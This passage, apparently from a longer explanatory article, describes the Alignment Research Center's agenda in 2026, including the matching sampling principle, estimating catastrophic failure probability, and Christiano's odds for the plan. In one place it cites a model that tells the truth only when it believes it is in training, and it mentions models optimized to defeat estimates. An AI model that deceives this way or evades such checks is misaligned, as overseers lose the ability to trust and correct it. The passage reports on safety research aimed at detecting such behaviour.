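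People still at ARC came to share some of these doubts, at least about anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View*, whose author doesn't speak for the whole organization, acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The author couldn't explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but work on the idea was mostly on hold.

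### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's main work in 2026 concerns the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of neural network, some method can estimate the network's behavior from its weights at least as well as sampling can. In its basic form, the principle is about average performance over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that satisfies it for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates.

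ARC therefore has its own problem of getting from the average case to the worst case. Trained networks have structure that random networks lack, and an estimator that works for random networks can be badly wrong on a trained one. ARC hopes to describe that structure well enough to treat the trained network as a typical member of a narrower class, and to give the estimator this description as advice.

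ARC plans to collect this advice by watching the network as it trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the finished code except what it outputs. If training could scramble a network's weights this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still understand it. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

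ARC's goal has also changed since 2021, from training an honest reporter to estimating the probability of catastrophic failure and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. This probability is an average over inputs, but ARC hopes to calculate it without first observing a failure, and to keep the estimate accurate even for a model optimized to defeat it.

Later in 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and gave the latest account of its prospects in *Returning to ARC*. He saw a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and saw ARC's work as a backup for that case. He now thought most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. But he wouldn't count on learning how to fix the current methods by watching them fail.

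According to Christiano, ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation's behavior has a good explanation, which he considered very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a neural network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network, which he considered less than 50% likely. If both are right, developers could predict when a model will stop behaving well. For example, they might find that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, even if it has never lied in a test.

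Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.
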